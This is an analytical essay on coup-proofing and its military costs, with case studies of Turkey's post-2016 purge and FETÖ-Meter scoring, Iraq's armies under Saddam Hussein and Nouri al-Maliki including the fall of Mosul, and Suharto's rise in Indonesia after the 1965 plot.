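Part of the claim is well supported. Fabricated evidence put hundreds of officers in prison, and the armed forces had to fill their posts. The ranks of the officers dismissed after the coup attempt are also consistent with the claim. Gurcan, a security analyst writing for the news site Al-Monitor in September 2016, found that the dismissals had mostly affected brigadier generals and rear admirals. These are junior ranks of general and admiral, and many who held them in 2016 would have been promoted during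 the years of the trials. But the same would be true of loyal officers at those ranks, and a dismissal does not prove that someone was a Gülenist or a plotter. Testing the claim would require comparing officers convicted of leading the coup attempt with loyal officers of the same rank, to see which group had more often taken over a Sledgehammer defendant's post.

If Gülenist officers did benefit, the trials alone were not enough. The government's influence over senior appointments was growing in those years, so it probably approved some of the promotions it later regretted.

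### The purge and the new chain of command

The military counted 8,651 soldiers as participants in the coup attempt, about 1.5 percent of its personnel. They included 1,676 privates and more than 1,200 cadets. By April 2021 the defence ministry had dismissed 21,650 people from the armed forces and was considering another 3,157, according to *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021).

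The purge removed a larger share of the most senior officers than of the officer corps as a whole. According to Gurcan, the number of generals and admirals fell from 325 in March 2016 to 206 in September, while the total number of officers fell by 8 percent. The armed forces promoted colonels or made them acting commanders, and Gurcan reported no shortage of generals. The special forces lost a disproportionate number of battalion commanders and team leaders. The Second Army, which guarded the Syrian border and fought the PKK in the southeast, lost fewer people than any other part of the army.

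The government also closed the military high schools and war academies and removed about 16,500 students, according to *The Legacy of Türkiye's Most Contested Coup Attempt*, an HSToday column by a critic of the government. That is about thirteen times the number of cadets who, by the military's count, took part in the coup attempt. A new National Defense University under a civilian rector took over officer training.

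Ülgül and Demir describe how presidential decrees of July 2018 then changed the chain of command. The chief of the general staff now answers to the defence ministry. The defence minister approves all promotions, and appoints and retires the force commanders without consulting the chief. More civilian ministers sit on the council that decides senior appointments. The president and vice president can also give orders directly to the commanders of the army, navy and air force without the chief's knowledge.

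Much of this could be seen as ordinary civilian control, which the European Union had been urging on Turkey since before the AKP came to power. Democracies commonly place their top general under a defence minister. The president's power to give orders directly to the force commanders is harder to defend as civilian control, because it bypasses the officer who is supposed to coordinate them. This makes it harder for a chief of staff to organise a coup, but it also lets one politician use part of the armed forces without the others knowing.

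Just after the coup attempt, the government also moved the coast guard and the gendarmerie, a military police force for rural areas, fully under the interior ministry. The ministry then tried to buy attack helicopters and armed drones for them, according to the Washington Institute's *Tentative Transition*. The police grew from 187,500 officers in 2007 to 255,974 in 2018 and took over the protection of parliament and the presidential palace from the army. Ülgül and Demir regard the transfer of the gendarmerie as counterbalancing. They conclude that the measures have worked so far but doubt that a future government with different politics could rely on an officer corps chosen by this one.

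### The FETÖ-Meter

In September 2016 a new unit in the navy's personnel department began ranking people by suspicion with an Excel spreadsheet known as the FETÖ-Meter. FETÖ is the Turkish government's name for the Gülen movement. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who designed the spreadsheet, called it a "decision support program". By September 2018, according to Daily Sabah, the authorities had used it to examine 810,000 serving and retired officers and their relatives, and had identified 4,500 suspects in the navy. Yaycı said he only had to write to an institution to get its data. His unit collected records from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking data. The navy commander ordered this collection, and Turkut and Yıldız found no law that allowed it.

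Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, published the scoring card in 2018, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. The unit monitored people who scored below 1 point and thoroughly investigated those who scored between 1 and 2. A score between 2 and 3 meant suspension or dismissal, and anyone with 3 or more had to be removed. The scoring criteria included the following:

| Criterion | Points |
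|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organisation that the government later dissolved | 3.0 |
| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.8–3.0 |
| Having a relative who lost a job by emergency decree | 0.05–2.5 |
| Having a relative who used or downloaded ByLock | 0.5–2.0 |
| Uneven marks in foreign-language exams | 0.8–1.5 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
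| Serving as a military attaché, at NATO or in another post abroad | 0.1–0.3 |
| Marrying within six months, after little or no engagement | 0.05 |

Downloading an app therefore counted for more than taking part in the coup attempt. An officer could also receive 2.5 points and face suspension or dismissal solely because his brother had lost his job by decree. Since the decrees cited no evidence, one untested accusation could become the basis for another. The unit counted first-, second- and third-degree relatives, as well as "all other relatives".

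A good career could have the same result. Suppose an officer graduated from military school with high marks (up to 0.2 points), earned early promotion (0.3) and excellent evaluations (0.6), attended the academy for general staff officers (0.7) and served at NATO (0.3). If he received the maximum for each and the spreadsheet added the points, he would score 2.1 without any link to Gülen.

The government believes that Gülenists leaked exam questions to one another and favoured each other for promotion. If they did, high marks and quick promotions would be some evidence that an officer was a Gülenist, but both are also common among good officers. Even a much better test would have caught many innocent people, because it covered so many. If the unit wrongly flagged only 1 percent of 810,000 people, it would accuse about 8,100, nearly as many as took part in the coup attempt.

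Daily Sabah reports that some of the officers the system detected cooperated and exposed others. Their cooperation is weak confirmation because, according to a man who attended one of Yaycı's briefings, Yaycı had offered officers a safe way out if they confessed. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former navy officers in exile, some of whom also described torture or threats in custody. One said the navy had dismissed him over ByLock before the intelligence service replied that it had found no trace of the app on his phone. Another had lost his job because his sister, a businesswoman with accounts at more than ten banks, kept one of them at Bank Asya. A third said the navy's reasons included his master's degree from Purdue University in the United States and his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam.

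All ten interviewees had reason to make the system look bad, and the researchers found them through personal contacts. Turkut and Yıldız also overstate the case when they write that every dismissal from the armed forces rested on the FETÖ-Meter. Gurcan dates the first four major purges to between 27 July and 7 September 2016, before the unit started work on 11 September, and the army also used a system of its own. But the evidence for the scoring card does not depend on the interviews, since the card's designer accepted it as authentic.

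Yaycı chose many of his staff from officers whom prosecutors had charged in the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer cases. These officers had good reason to believe that Gülenists had framed them, but they also had a motive for revenge. An interviewee who worked in the unit for three months said the unit built its lists on names that such officers had collected before 2016. Yaycı said he had begun designing the system seven or eight years before the coup attempt.

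### Pilots, al-Bab and drones

The evidence that the purge damaged the military is clearest for the air force. About two dozen F-16 pilots joined the coup attempt, but the government removed more than 300 in the days that followed, according to the Atlantic Council's *Turkey's fighter pilot problems*. The number of pilots per aircraft fell from over 1.25 to 0.8, so the remaining pilots had to fly more and rest less. In August 2016 the defence minister said 265 pilots had been dismissed and denied that the purge would disrupt the fight against Islamic State, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pilot Shortage Abroad*. Later estimates run as high as 850, probably because they cover a longer period and more kinds of pilot.

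Turkey could not quickly replace the pilots it had lost. The Atlantic Council calculated that new cadets would need four years at the academy, about 15 months to qualify on the F-16 and at least three years of flying beside experienced pilots. This adds up to more than eight years, and the training requires the kind of experienced pilots and instructors the air force had just lost. The government threatened to cancel the civil licences of 330 former pilots unless they came back for four years. Only 40 responded, according to Arabian Aerospace's *Turkey faces serious test over training capabilities*.

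The purge worsened an existing shortage of pilots. A 2012 law had shortened pilots' compulsory service, and 251 experienced pilots resigned before the government amended it. By May 2016, two months before the coup attempt, the air force lacked 554 pilots, including 190 for fast jets.

The evidence from combat is more mixed. On 24 August 2016, forty days after the coup attempt, Turkey sent troops into northern Syria alongside Syrian rebels in Operation Euphrates Shield. They captured more than 2,000 square kilometres within four months, according to Bellingcat's *The Battle for Al-Bab* (2017). The Turkish research institute EDAM (2017) praised the speed of the early advance and the coordination between the forces. The state broadcaster TRT World cites the operation as proof that the military recovered quickly. Gurcan's sources also told him that the operation had raised morale and that officers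 were giving up leave to volunteer.

The advance slowed at the city of al-Bab, where Islamic State destroyed several Turkish tanks in December 2016. *Leopards in a Trap*, in the Polish military magazine Polska Zbrojna, concludes that the crews had attacked without proper infantry protection. The army had just lost many of its commanders in the purge, which could explain such mistakes, but the Second Army, which ran the operation, had lost relatively few. Islamic State had also changed its tactics and was trying to inflict as many losses as possible rather than hold ground, and the American-led coalition was unwilling to join the offensive despite Turkish requests for air support. Turkish troops and their Syrian allies took the city in February 2017, but it is impossible to tell from the battle how the same army would have fought without the purge.

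Comparing Euphrates Shield with the next campaign does not help much more. TASAM's *Assessing the Post-July 15 Turkish Military* compares the operation, which lasted 216 days, with the 58-day Operation Olive Branch against Kurdish fighters in Afrin in 2018. The armed forces may have recovered or learned from their mistakes by then, but they also faced a different enemy on different ground. Syrian rebels fought beside them both times, so neither campaign tested Turkish infantry alone.

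By 2020 drones were doing some of the work of crewed aircraft. On 27 February that year, an air strike killed 34 Turkish soldiers in the Syrian province of Idlib. Turkey responded with a week of attacks by drones, artillery and rockets as well as crewed platforms, according to the Washington Institute. The success of such attacks is little evidence of whether the fighter squadrons had recovered, since drones do not need F-16 pilots. It also cannot be credited to the post-coup reforms alone, because Turkey's defence industry was expanding in the same years.

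Other events may also explain some of the military's later problems. The United States excluded Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme after Turkey bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and the modernisation of Turkey's F-16s fell behind schedule. Some analysts think the purge contributed to Turkey's turn towards Russia by removing officers who favoured the Western alliance. If they are right, part of this damage was an indirect result of the purge. Low morale is also hard to trace to a single event. The Strategic Studies Institute's *The Great Purge and the Future of the Turkish Military* cites a 2014 book that already described the officer corps as demoralised, when many of the Sledgehammer defendants had only just left prison or were awaiting retrial.

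## Iraq's armies under Saddam Hussein and Nouri al-Maliki

The Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 offers a better comparison than Turkey's campaigns in Syria, which cannot show how the same army would have fought without a purge. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, spent the war's first six years guarding against his own officers, then loosened his control over part of the army while it was still fighting Iran. Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's elected prime minister from 2006 to 2014, used some of Saddam's methods under a parliamentary constitution, and his army lost the country's second-largest city within days to a much smaller force.

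Saddam and Maliki both had reason to fear a coup. Iraqi soldiers staged seven between 1936 and 1941, and more followed in 1958, 1963 and 1968. The 1968 coup brought Saddam's Baath Party to power with the help of three army officers. The party removed its military allies within two weeks, and Saddam escorted one of them out at gunpoint to become ambassador to Morocco.

### How Saddam protected himself

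While Saddam was still deputy to President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, he gave key posts in the officer corps to relatives from Tikrit, both men's home town. A cousin became defence minister and purged more officers. After Saddam took the presidency in 1979, he promoted lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, though they had never held the commands in between.

Saddam also kept two forces outside the normal chain of command. The Republican Guard, which reported only to him, began in 1963 as an armoured brigade around Baghdad, according to *Iraq's Republican Guard* (Eisenstadt, 1991). The Popular Army, a party militia, grew from 100,000 men in 1979 to 250,000 in 1980, when the regular army had about 200,000 ground troops. The Washington Institute later concluded that staff officers could launch a coup but could not sustain it without combat units close to Baghdad, so only the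 Republican Guard could realistically overthrow Saddam. He therefore depended heavily on the Guard's loyalty.

By one estimate, a fifth of Iraq's active labour force in 1980 worked for the army, the police or the intelligence agencies. Political officers in army units reported to Saddam on their commanders. In one recorded meeting he told his generals that an intelligence officer had been eavesdropping on them. Officers grew afraid to talk to one another in case someone accused them of plotting.

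Other controls limited what the army could do. Few officers went abroad to train on their new Soviet weapons, because Saddam feared they would return with communist ideas. Quinlivan lists technical skill among the features of Iraq's coup-proofing, but Saddam admitted to his generals, probably in the mid-1980s, that the army had gone into the war without enough training. He rotated officers often and discouraged the army and air force from working together in case they planned a coup. Troops could retreat only if the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio, and a Punishment Corps behind the lines enforced the rule.

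It is unclear how many of the plots Saddam announced were real. He claimed to have uncovered several inside the security services in the 1970s, but historians can confirm only the one in 1973. In July 1979 he accused senior party members of a Syrian-backed plot, had them arrested at a meeting and forced the others present to take part in the executions. Some of the threats against him were real, though. Shia opponents of the regime tried to assassinate him five times in 1981 alone.

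### The war with Iran

In *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used captured Iraqi records and other sources to study how these controls affected the fighting. She looked at how Saddam managed promotions, training, command and information, then judged whether units held together, used their weapons competently and could combine infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft. Iraq's wealth, culture and form of government barely changed during the war, so they cannot easily explain why some units improved.

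Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with about 2,750 tanks against some 500 working Iranian ones. At Khorramshahr, 3,000 Iranian regular soldiers and several thousand Revolutionary Guards, armed with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs, held out for four weeks. The Iraqis had not trained for urban fighting and suffered 8,000 casualties taking the city. Yet Iraqi engineers moved an entire armoured division across the Karun River in the dark. Talmadge suggests that Saddam could safely let engineers become good at building bridges, but that officers who could manoeuvre tanks or coordinate air strikes might use those skills against him.

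In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Saddam had left its defense to a division of Popular Army militia and 1,000 reservists, and most of them fled within two days. Any garrison would have struggled against a surprise attack in a rainstorm, with a local Iranian advantage of about twenty to one. But Iraqi commanders made the defeat worse by hiding their first losses because they feared punishment. Even the Republican Guard failed to retake the peninsula.

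The connection with coup-proofing is clearest at the Iranian town of Mehran, which Iraq seized that May. The Iraqi general, Adin Tawfiq, wanted to occupy the surrounding heights. Saddam refused, apparently because this would have required elite troops he was keeping to defend Baghdad. The Iranians took the heights and attacked. Tawfiq asked for air support, but his request had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

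After these defeats, Iraq's generals pressed Saddam for more freedom, and he gave it mainly to the Republican Guard. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to at least 25 by the end. Talmadge describes the following changes:

| Area | Before 1986 | Republican Guard from 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | Mostly party loyalty and family ties | More weight on performance in battle, though most top commanders were still Sunnis from Tikrit |
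| Training | Short and irregular | Intensive exercises, including attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
| Command | Most decisions made in Baghdad; constant rotation of officers | More authority for field commanders; an end to constant rotation |
| Information | Little contact between services; officers hid bad news | Direct contact between services and faster reports to the front |

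The first signs of improvement came around Basra in early 1987, when some regular army units broke under Iranian attack but the Republican Guard held. The Guard still could not mount an effective counterattack then, but it could by April 1988. That month, about 100,000 Iraqi troops, most of them from the Guard, retook Faw in 35 hours and lost roughly 1,000 men. Units landing from the sea met others advancing by land as planned, and artillery and aircraft responded to the ground troops' needs. Iraq won four more offensives by July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

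Iraq had other advantages at Faw in 1988. Talmadge's figures for the Iranian garrison range from 5,000 to 15,000, so the Iraqis outnumbered it by at least six to one. They attacked on the first day of Ramadan and used nerve gas. Iran was also running short of volunteers after years of heavy losses. Talmadge replies that Iraq had often had better weapons, and sometimes more men, without being able to coordinate an attack. That is a good argument that the reforms helped, but it does not show how much. Saddam had also moved the best officers from the rest of the army into the Guard, so some of its improvement came from those officers rather than from better rules.

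Saddam still protected himself by drawing on the original Republican Guard to create a Special Republican Guard in Baghdad and by tightening his hold on the civilian state. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) traces the reforms to a change in how he saw the threats he faced. By 1986 he apparently considered Iran more dangerous than his enemies at home. Once the war ended, he removed much of the leadership that had won it. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a strong foreign enemy helps keep generals loyal.

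### How Maliki bypassed parliament and the chain of command

The United States dissolved Saddam's army after invading Iraq in 2003 and built a new one. When Maliki became prime minister in 2006, the army formally answered to a defence minister and a chief of staff. WikiLeaks' *Cable 07BAGHDAD1593* (2007), a leaked American embassy report, names a military coup and a Baathist revival as his two great fears. Within weeks of taking office, he set up a military staff called the Office of the Commander in Chief, as his predecessor had done. According to Rudaw's *Iraq's New Premier Shakes Up Military*, it oversaw the defence and interior ministries, and its head reported directly to Maliki. He could therefore send orders to commanders without going through either ministry.

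Regional headquarters called operations commands supervised security in one or more provinces (Ali, 2014). In 2013 Maliki merged two commands in Baghdad into the Baghdad Operations Command, according to RANE's *Iraq's al-Maliki tries to garner military and militia support* (2014). This gave one headquarters more control over troops in the capital, the opposite of setting forces against each other. The merger protected Maliki only if the commander was loyal and his soldiers obeyed him, and RANE warned that a loyal commander did not guarantee a loyal unit.

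Parliament was supposed to vote on senior military appointments. Maliki, like other Iraqi prime ministers, avoided the vote by naming acting commanders. Al-Monitor's *Iraq public officials appointed by proxy* (2016) attributes the practice to parties failing to agree on how to share out the posts, so it was not purely a power grab. But it left officers dependent on the prime minister who had chosen them. The practice outlasted Maliki. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mohammed Shia al-Sudani made himself acting defence minister, according to 964media's *Sudani appoints himself defense minister after Abbasi takes parliamentary seat*.

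Maliki took some units out of the military chain of command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin names the 56th Brigade, which guarded government buildings in Baghdad, and two Presidential Guard brigades in an article republished by Strategic Study India (2014). Maliki replaced their experienced commanders with men personally loyal to him. From 2010 he was also interim interior minister, which gave him direct control of the Federal Police and the Border Guard as counterweights to the army.

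Maliki's power extended beyond the security forces. Soon after his second term began in December 2010, the supreme court granted his government's request to place the electoral commission, the central bank and the anti-corruption agency under the cabinet. Dawn reported that critics called the ruling a "coup". A court had approved the change, so it was not a coup in the usual sense, but it put the electoral commission under a prime minister who had to win elections to stay in office.

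Iraqi authorities also brought security charges against Maliki's rivals. In December 2011, a day after the last American troops left, they issued an arrest warrant for Vice President Tariq al-Hashimi, a leading Sunni politician, for allegedly running death squads. He fled and called the case political. A court sentenced him to death in his absence in 2012. That December, security forces arrested bodyguards of the Sunni finance minister, Rafi al-Issawi, which set off large protests in Sunni areas.

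The accusations may have had some basis, because politicians on several sides had ties to armed groups. But Maliki had protected an ally from similar accusations. According to Parker, Coles and Salman (2014), American officials pressed him in late 2006 to dismiss and try Mahdi Gharawi, a Shia police general whom they accused of letting his brigades serve as a front for militias suspected of killing hundreds of people. Maliki moved Gharawi to another post but would not put him on trial. Gharawi denied any wrongdoing. In 2011 Maliki sent him to Mosul, and in March 2014 he made him commander of all forces in the surrounding province of Nineveh.

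### The fall of Mosul

In late May 2014, Iraqi forces in Mosul arrested seven members of Islamic State and learned that the group planned to attack in early June. Gharawi asked Baghdad for reinforcements, but senior officers refused. Before dawn on 6 June, several hundred fighters in pickup trucks drove in from the desert. One of them later told a friend that they had hoped to hold one neighbourhood for a few hours. Over the next few days, the attacking force grew to more than 2,000.

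On paper, Mosul had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police, but officials there told Parker and colleagues that at most 10,000 were present. Gulf News' *Mosul commander was vacationing amid Daesh takeover* reports that a parliamentary inquiry found less than 30 percent of the planned force there. If the inquiry started from the same total, that would be fewer than 7,500. Rudaw's *The fall of Mosul* describes 100,000 soldiers and police leaving the city, which is four times the force on paper and hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

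The Sixth Brigade, part of Mosul's first line of defence, was supposed to have 2,500 men and had about 500. The inquiry put the share on duty at a quarter. An inspection before the attack had found that half the soldiers did not exist and that half of the rest were on leave at any given time. Many of the missing men were "ghost soldiers", who gave their officers half their pay and stayed at home. Defence ministry investigators had reported the problem in 2013, but a sergeant in Mosul said they received no answer.

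Even so, the defenders outnumbered the attackers. On 7 June, Maliki sent two senior generals, Aboud Qanbar and Ali Ghaidan, who outranked Gharawi and took over from him. Qanbar belonged to Maliki's tribe and had been among the first people appointed to the Office of the Commander in Chief. The same day, the president of Iraq's Kurdish region offered to send troops. Maliki, who distrusted the Kurds, refused twice. On 8 June, Qanbar and Ghaidan dismissed a divisional commander for refusing to send men to defend a hotel that the police were using as a base.

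A truck bomb hit the hotel on the afternoon of 9 June, and the defence of western Mosul collapsed. At about 9:30 that evening, Qanbar and Ghaidan told Gharawi they were moving across the Tigris, and took most of his bodyguards with them. Soldiers who saw the convoy thought their generals were fleeing. Within a few hours most of the Second Division, which had done little fighting in the east of the city, had deserted. The chief of staff in Baghdad, Babakir Zebari, urged Gharawi to escape, but Gharawi said he needed permission from Maliki's military office.

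Nobody has established who ordered the withdrawal. Zebari said he did not know, because Qanbar and Ghaidan bypassed the defence ministry and reported directly to Maliki. DW mentions alleged phone recordings of Maliki giving the order. Maliki blamed foreign countries, rival politicians and unnamed commanders. The defence ministry charged Gharawi with dereliction of duty, while Maliki promoted Qanbar and tried to protect Ghaidan. Islamic State meanwhile advanced to within 95 miles of Baghdad, and four Iraqi divisions collapsed.

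### What caused the collapse

Corruption explains the missing soldiers better than coup-proofing does, and it also reduced support for the army in the city. The inquiry found that soldiers arrested people in large numbers and charged relatives $2,000 to $3,000 for each release. The National's *The police evaporated* (2024) adds that they extorted money from merchants whose lorries passed through checkpoints. A prime minister who chooses officers for loyalty may be slow to punish them for theft, but there is no direct evidence that Maliki tolerated ghost soldiers in exchange for loyalty.

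Sectarian policy helped Islamic State win support inside Mosul. Many Sunnis in the city accused Gharawi's men of unlawful killings, and some residents welcomed the attackers. Part of this policy was also coup-proofing. From 2008 Maliki replaced Kurdish officers, whose loyalty he doubted, with his own men in Mosul's two army divisions. This strengthened his hold on the divisions but antagonised people whose help he later needed.

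The dissolution of the old army in 2003 left Iraq without working military institutions, but the country still had experienced officers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), 70 percent of the new officer corps had served under Saddam. Parliament's defence committee rarely met because travelling to the building was dangerous, so civilian oversight was weak even before Maliki tightened his control. Jim Dubik, an American general who led the training of Iraqi forces in 2007 and 2008, told Parker and Ryan that their leadership had "eroded" since then. If he is right, the 2003 dissolution cannot fully explain the army's collapse.

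The war in Syria gave Islamic State a base, and at least 400 fighters crossed from there to Mosul during the battle. Fighting in Anbar province had also drawn away most of Mosul's tanks and much of its infantry. More than 6,000 soldiers had died in Anbar and 12,000 had deserted, so any Iraqi government would have struggled to reinforce the city.

Maliki's coup-proofing matters most in explaining the last three days before Mosul fell. It put two generals who answered to him personally in charge of the defence, left the chief of staff guessing about their orders and made a surrounded commander wait for permission to leave. Maliki also went without the only reinforcements on offer because he was suspicious of the Kurds. None of this proves that an army with a normal chain of command would have held Mosul. Talmadge could compare reformed and unreformed Iraqi units in the same battles, but no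 such comparison exists for 2014.

### Protection from coups, exposure to attack

Iraq's experience under both leaders suggests that protecting a government against its own soldiers can leave the country more exposed to an outside enemy. The person who decides how much of that risk to accept may also have different interests from the public. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin publishes article on coup prevention in Iraq*, De Bruin considers Maliki's choices rational because a coup has such serious consequences for a leader personally. Soldiers and civilians in Mosul suffered much of the harm from those choices.

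Neither man fell to a coup, though this does not prove that their precautions prevented one. Saddam ruled until the American invasion of 2003. Maliki had guarded his office against internal threats, but he resigned in August 2014 partly because he had lost Mosul to an outside one. His successor, Haider al-Abadi, closed the Office of the Commander in Chief and retired Qanbar and Ghaidan. By July 2026, however, another prime minister had ordered a new office with the same name to oversee the defence and interior ministries, the counter-terrorism service and the national intelligence service, according to Channel8's *Iraqi PM Orders Major Restructuring of National Security Apparatus*.

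## Indonesia in 1965 and the use of a failed plot to take power

In Turkey and Iraq, leaders who feared a coup gained power by guarding against one. In Indonesia, Major General Suharto put down a plot in October 1965 and used the emergency to push aside President Sukarno, whom he claimed to be protecting. Sukarno had led the country since he and Mohammad Hatta declared independence in 1945. He drew much of his power from balancing the army against the Indonesian Communist Party, or PKI, which had about three million members but could not win office because Sukarno had ended elections. By March 1967 the army had destroyed the party and Suharto had replaced Sukarno. Suharto stayed in power until 1998.

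### The 30 September Movement

At about four in the morning on 1 October 1965, soldiers left a disused rubber plantation outside Jakarta and drove to the homes of seven generals. According to the CIA's *Indonesia 1965* (1968), four companies took part, one of them from Sukarno's palace guard. The soldiers told the generals that the president wanted to see them. They killed the army commander, Ahmad Yani, and two other generals during the raids, then killed three more at the plantation and threw all six bodies into a well. The seventh, defence minister Abdul Haris Nasution, escaped over his garden wall, but the raiders fatally wounded his young daughter. They also mistook his adjutant, Pierre Tendean, for him, took him to the plantation, killed him and threw his body into the same well.

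The plotters seized the national radio station and called themselves the 30 September Movement. They said they were protecting President Sukarno from an imminent coup by right-wing generals. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Untung, commanded a battalion of the palace guard, and some of the plot's troops came from that same unit, which was supposed to protect the president.

The movement held the radio station and Jakarta's central square for about twelve hours. Suharto counterattacked that evening, and by the next morning his forces had captured the rebels or driven them out of the capital. In Central Java, where other soldiers had kidnapped five of their commanders, the revolt lasted until 3 October.

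Brigadier General Supardjo, one of the plotters, analysed the failure while in hiding in 1966, and Budiardjo's *Book Review* (2007) summarises his main criticisms. The leaders had no fallback plan, had hardly considered what to do after the kidnappings and had not arranged food for their troops. They had apparently meant to bring the generals to Sukarno alive to answer for their activities, but the generals were killed. Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve in Jakarta, was not on their list of targets, and they posted no soldiers around his headquarters.

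It is doubtful that this was a coup attempt. The CIA study calls it a purge of the army leadership, because the plotters do not seem to have wanted to overthrow Sukarno. They came closer to claiming power at two in the afternoon, when they announced a "Revolution Council". But Suharto had already sent a telegram that morning telling the army commander in Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra, that a "coup movement" had occurred in the capital. The historian Jess Melvin (2017), in *Mechanics of Mass Murder*, describes the telegram as the first known order to call the events a coup.

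### From army commander to president

Yani's death left the army without a commander, and Suharto took over on the morning of 1 October. Sukarno ordered him to step down, but he refused, according to The Jakarta Post's *55 years of impunity* (2020). Sukarno then made another general, Pranoto Reksosamudro, acting head of the army. Suharto formally replaced Pranoto on 14 October, and the authorities later held Pranoto for 15 years without trial over his alleged part in the plot.

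Suharto also acquired powers over civilians. In 1964 army leaders had persuaded Sukarno to sign a decree for his campaign against neighbouring Malaysia. The decree let the military impose martial law inside Indonesia without consulting him first. Suharto took control of the command that held this power and declared martial law in Sumatra on 1 October. Two days later Sukarno authorised him to restore order, which led to the creation of a new security command, Kopkamtib, on 10 October. Kopkamtib allowed soldiers to act outside the law by citing the emergency, according to the historian John Roosa in *Dalih Pembunuhan Massal* (2008), the Indonesian edition of his *Pretext for Mass Murder*.

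The army used the newspapers and broadcasters it controlled to turn the public against the PKI. These outlets reported that communists had danced naked while torturing the generals and slashing them with razors. The army had evidence at the time that the stories were false, because doctors at its own hospital had examined the bodies and found only bullet and bayonet wounds, with no mutilation. The government kept the doctors' report secret, and a researcher discovered a copy in the 1980s.

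Sukarno called the movement a ripple in the ocean of the Indonesian revolution and wanted to settle it quietly, but Suharto blamed the entire PKI. From late 1965 to mid-1966 the army and allied militias killed an estimated 200,000 to one million people, most of them in Central Java, East Java and Bali. Roosa puts the number of arrests at more than one and a half million, and many prisoners spent over a decade in jail without trial. The American government welcomed the campaign. Robert Martens, who worked at its embassy in Jakarta, later wrote that he had handed over the names of "a few thousand" party leaders and senior members.

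The killings also left Sukarno without the party he had used as a counterweight to the army. On 11 March 1966 he signed an order authorizing Suharto to take whatever steps he thought necessary to restore security. Suharto used it to ban the PKI the next day. By the end of the month he could appoint and dismiss ministers, so he was running the government while Sukarno was still president. Suharto became acting president on 12 March 1967.

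Roosa calls this a "creeping coup" carried out under cover of preventing one. Sukarno was still too popular to remove openly, so Suharto professed loyalty throughout and obtained the president's signature for his most important powers. He openly disobeyed the president only in his first step, when he kept command of the army against orders. That makes it hard to say which day he seized power.

### The army's records from Aceh

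For about fifty years, the Indonesian military described the killings as a spontaneous uprising by the people. Researchers suspected that the army had directed the killings but had almost no written orders to prove it. In 2010 Melvin visited the former intelligence agency's archive in Aceh and asked for files by date. The staff gave her a box containing 3,000 pages of classified military documents.

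With these files and a report by Aceh's military command, Melvin reconstructed how the campaign began. At midnight on 1 October, the army's commander for Sumatra, Ahmad Mokoginta, ordered all members of the armed forces to annihilate the "counter-revolution" down to its roots. On 4 October Aceh's top military and civilian officials declared it "mandatory" for the people to help. The provincial commander, Ishak Djuarsa, then toured the districts. A schoolteacher who heard him speak in Central Aceh recalled that he threatened to punish anyone who found PKI members and did not kill them.

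Public killings in the districts began only after these visits. The army recorded 1,941 deaths, often with the victim's name, age and organisation, but it listed the killers as unknown. On 14 October Djuarsa set up a "War Room" to coordinate the campaign. Six days later he banned people linked to the PKI from leaving home and ordered the leaders of its organisations to report to the authorities by 25 October. Soldiers rounded up those who did not report, then drove prisoners in batches to beaches, mountain roads and plantations, where they or civilians under their control killed the prisoners.

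The records are strong evidence that the army directed the violence in Aceh, because the officers who wrote them had no reason to incriminate themselves. They are less complete on the killings of prisoners, for which Melvin relies heavily on interviews with survivors, witnesses and perpetrators. The orders to civilians and the killing of people already in custody make it implausible that what followed was an effort to defeat armed rebels, although Mokoginta's order, which did not name the PKI, could be read that way on its own.

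Generalising from Aceh to the whole country is harder. Melvin assumes that Suharto sent his telegram of 1 October to every provincial commander, but her copy is the one sent to Aceh, and the largest massacres happened elsewhere. Roosa's later interviews in Java and Bali provide some of the missing evidence. In a talk described by Stanford FSI, he argued that the high command pushed regional and district commanders to make detainees disappear, and that army officers recruited civilians to help them.

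### Who planned the movement?

Suharto's government insisted that the PKI had planned the whole affair. Roosa doubts that a civilian party could have given orders to soldiers, or that a party growing stronger in open politics would have risked a conspiracy. Benedict Anderson and Harold Crouch, both specialists on Indonesia, thought discontented officers had played the leading role. Crouch thought the trial records could easily support the view that these officers had started the plot and brought in a few PKI leaders to help. The movement claimed to be an internal army affair, but this is hard to reconcile with PKI figures' part in leading it.

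One of those figures was Sjam Kamaruzaman, who ran the party's Special Bureau, a secret office that cultivated sympathetic officers. The Dutch scholar W. F. Wertheim suggested that Sjam was an army agent who had infiltrated the party. Roosa rejects this too. A former senior party member, whom he calls Hasan, told him that Sjam took his orders from the party chairman, D. N. Aidit.

Others suspect Suharto. Two of the plot's leaders were his friends, and one of them, Colonel Abdul Latief, said he had told Suharto about it beforehand. Latief never said much more about the plot, even after his release in 1998. According to the CIA study, army intelligence warned Yani in mid-September of a plan to assassinate generals, and Suharto was among the targets named. The plotters may have dropped him because they expected his support, but the warning may also have been inaccurate. Three later books instead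 accuse Sukarno, a claim Roosa dismisses as baseless.

Roosa concludes that the party's chairman, Aidit, and Sjam helped organise the movement but that "the party as an institution was not responsible". Aidit had heard that a "Council of Generals" was planning a coup, and there were reports that Sukarno might soon die. According to Hasan, the party leadership decided to have the Special Bureau act before the generals could. Aidit also saw a successful military coup in Algeria that June as a possible model. He told the party's politburo that progressive officers would move against the generals, but he kept contact with those officers to himself. Ordinary members were to listen to the radio and support the Revolution Council.

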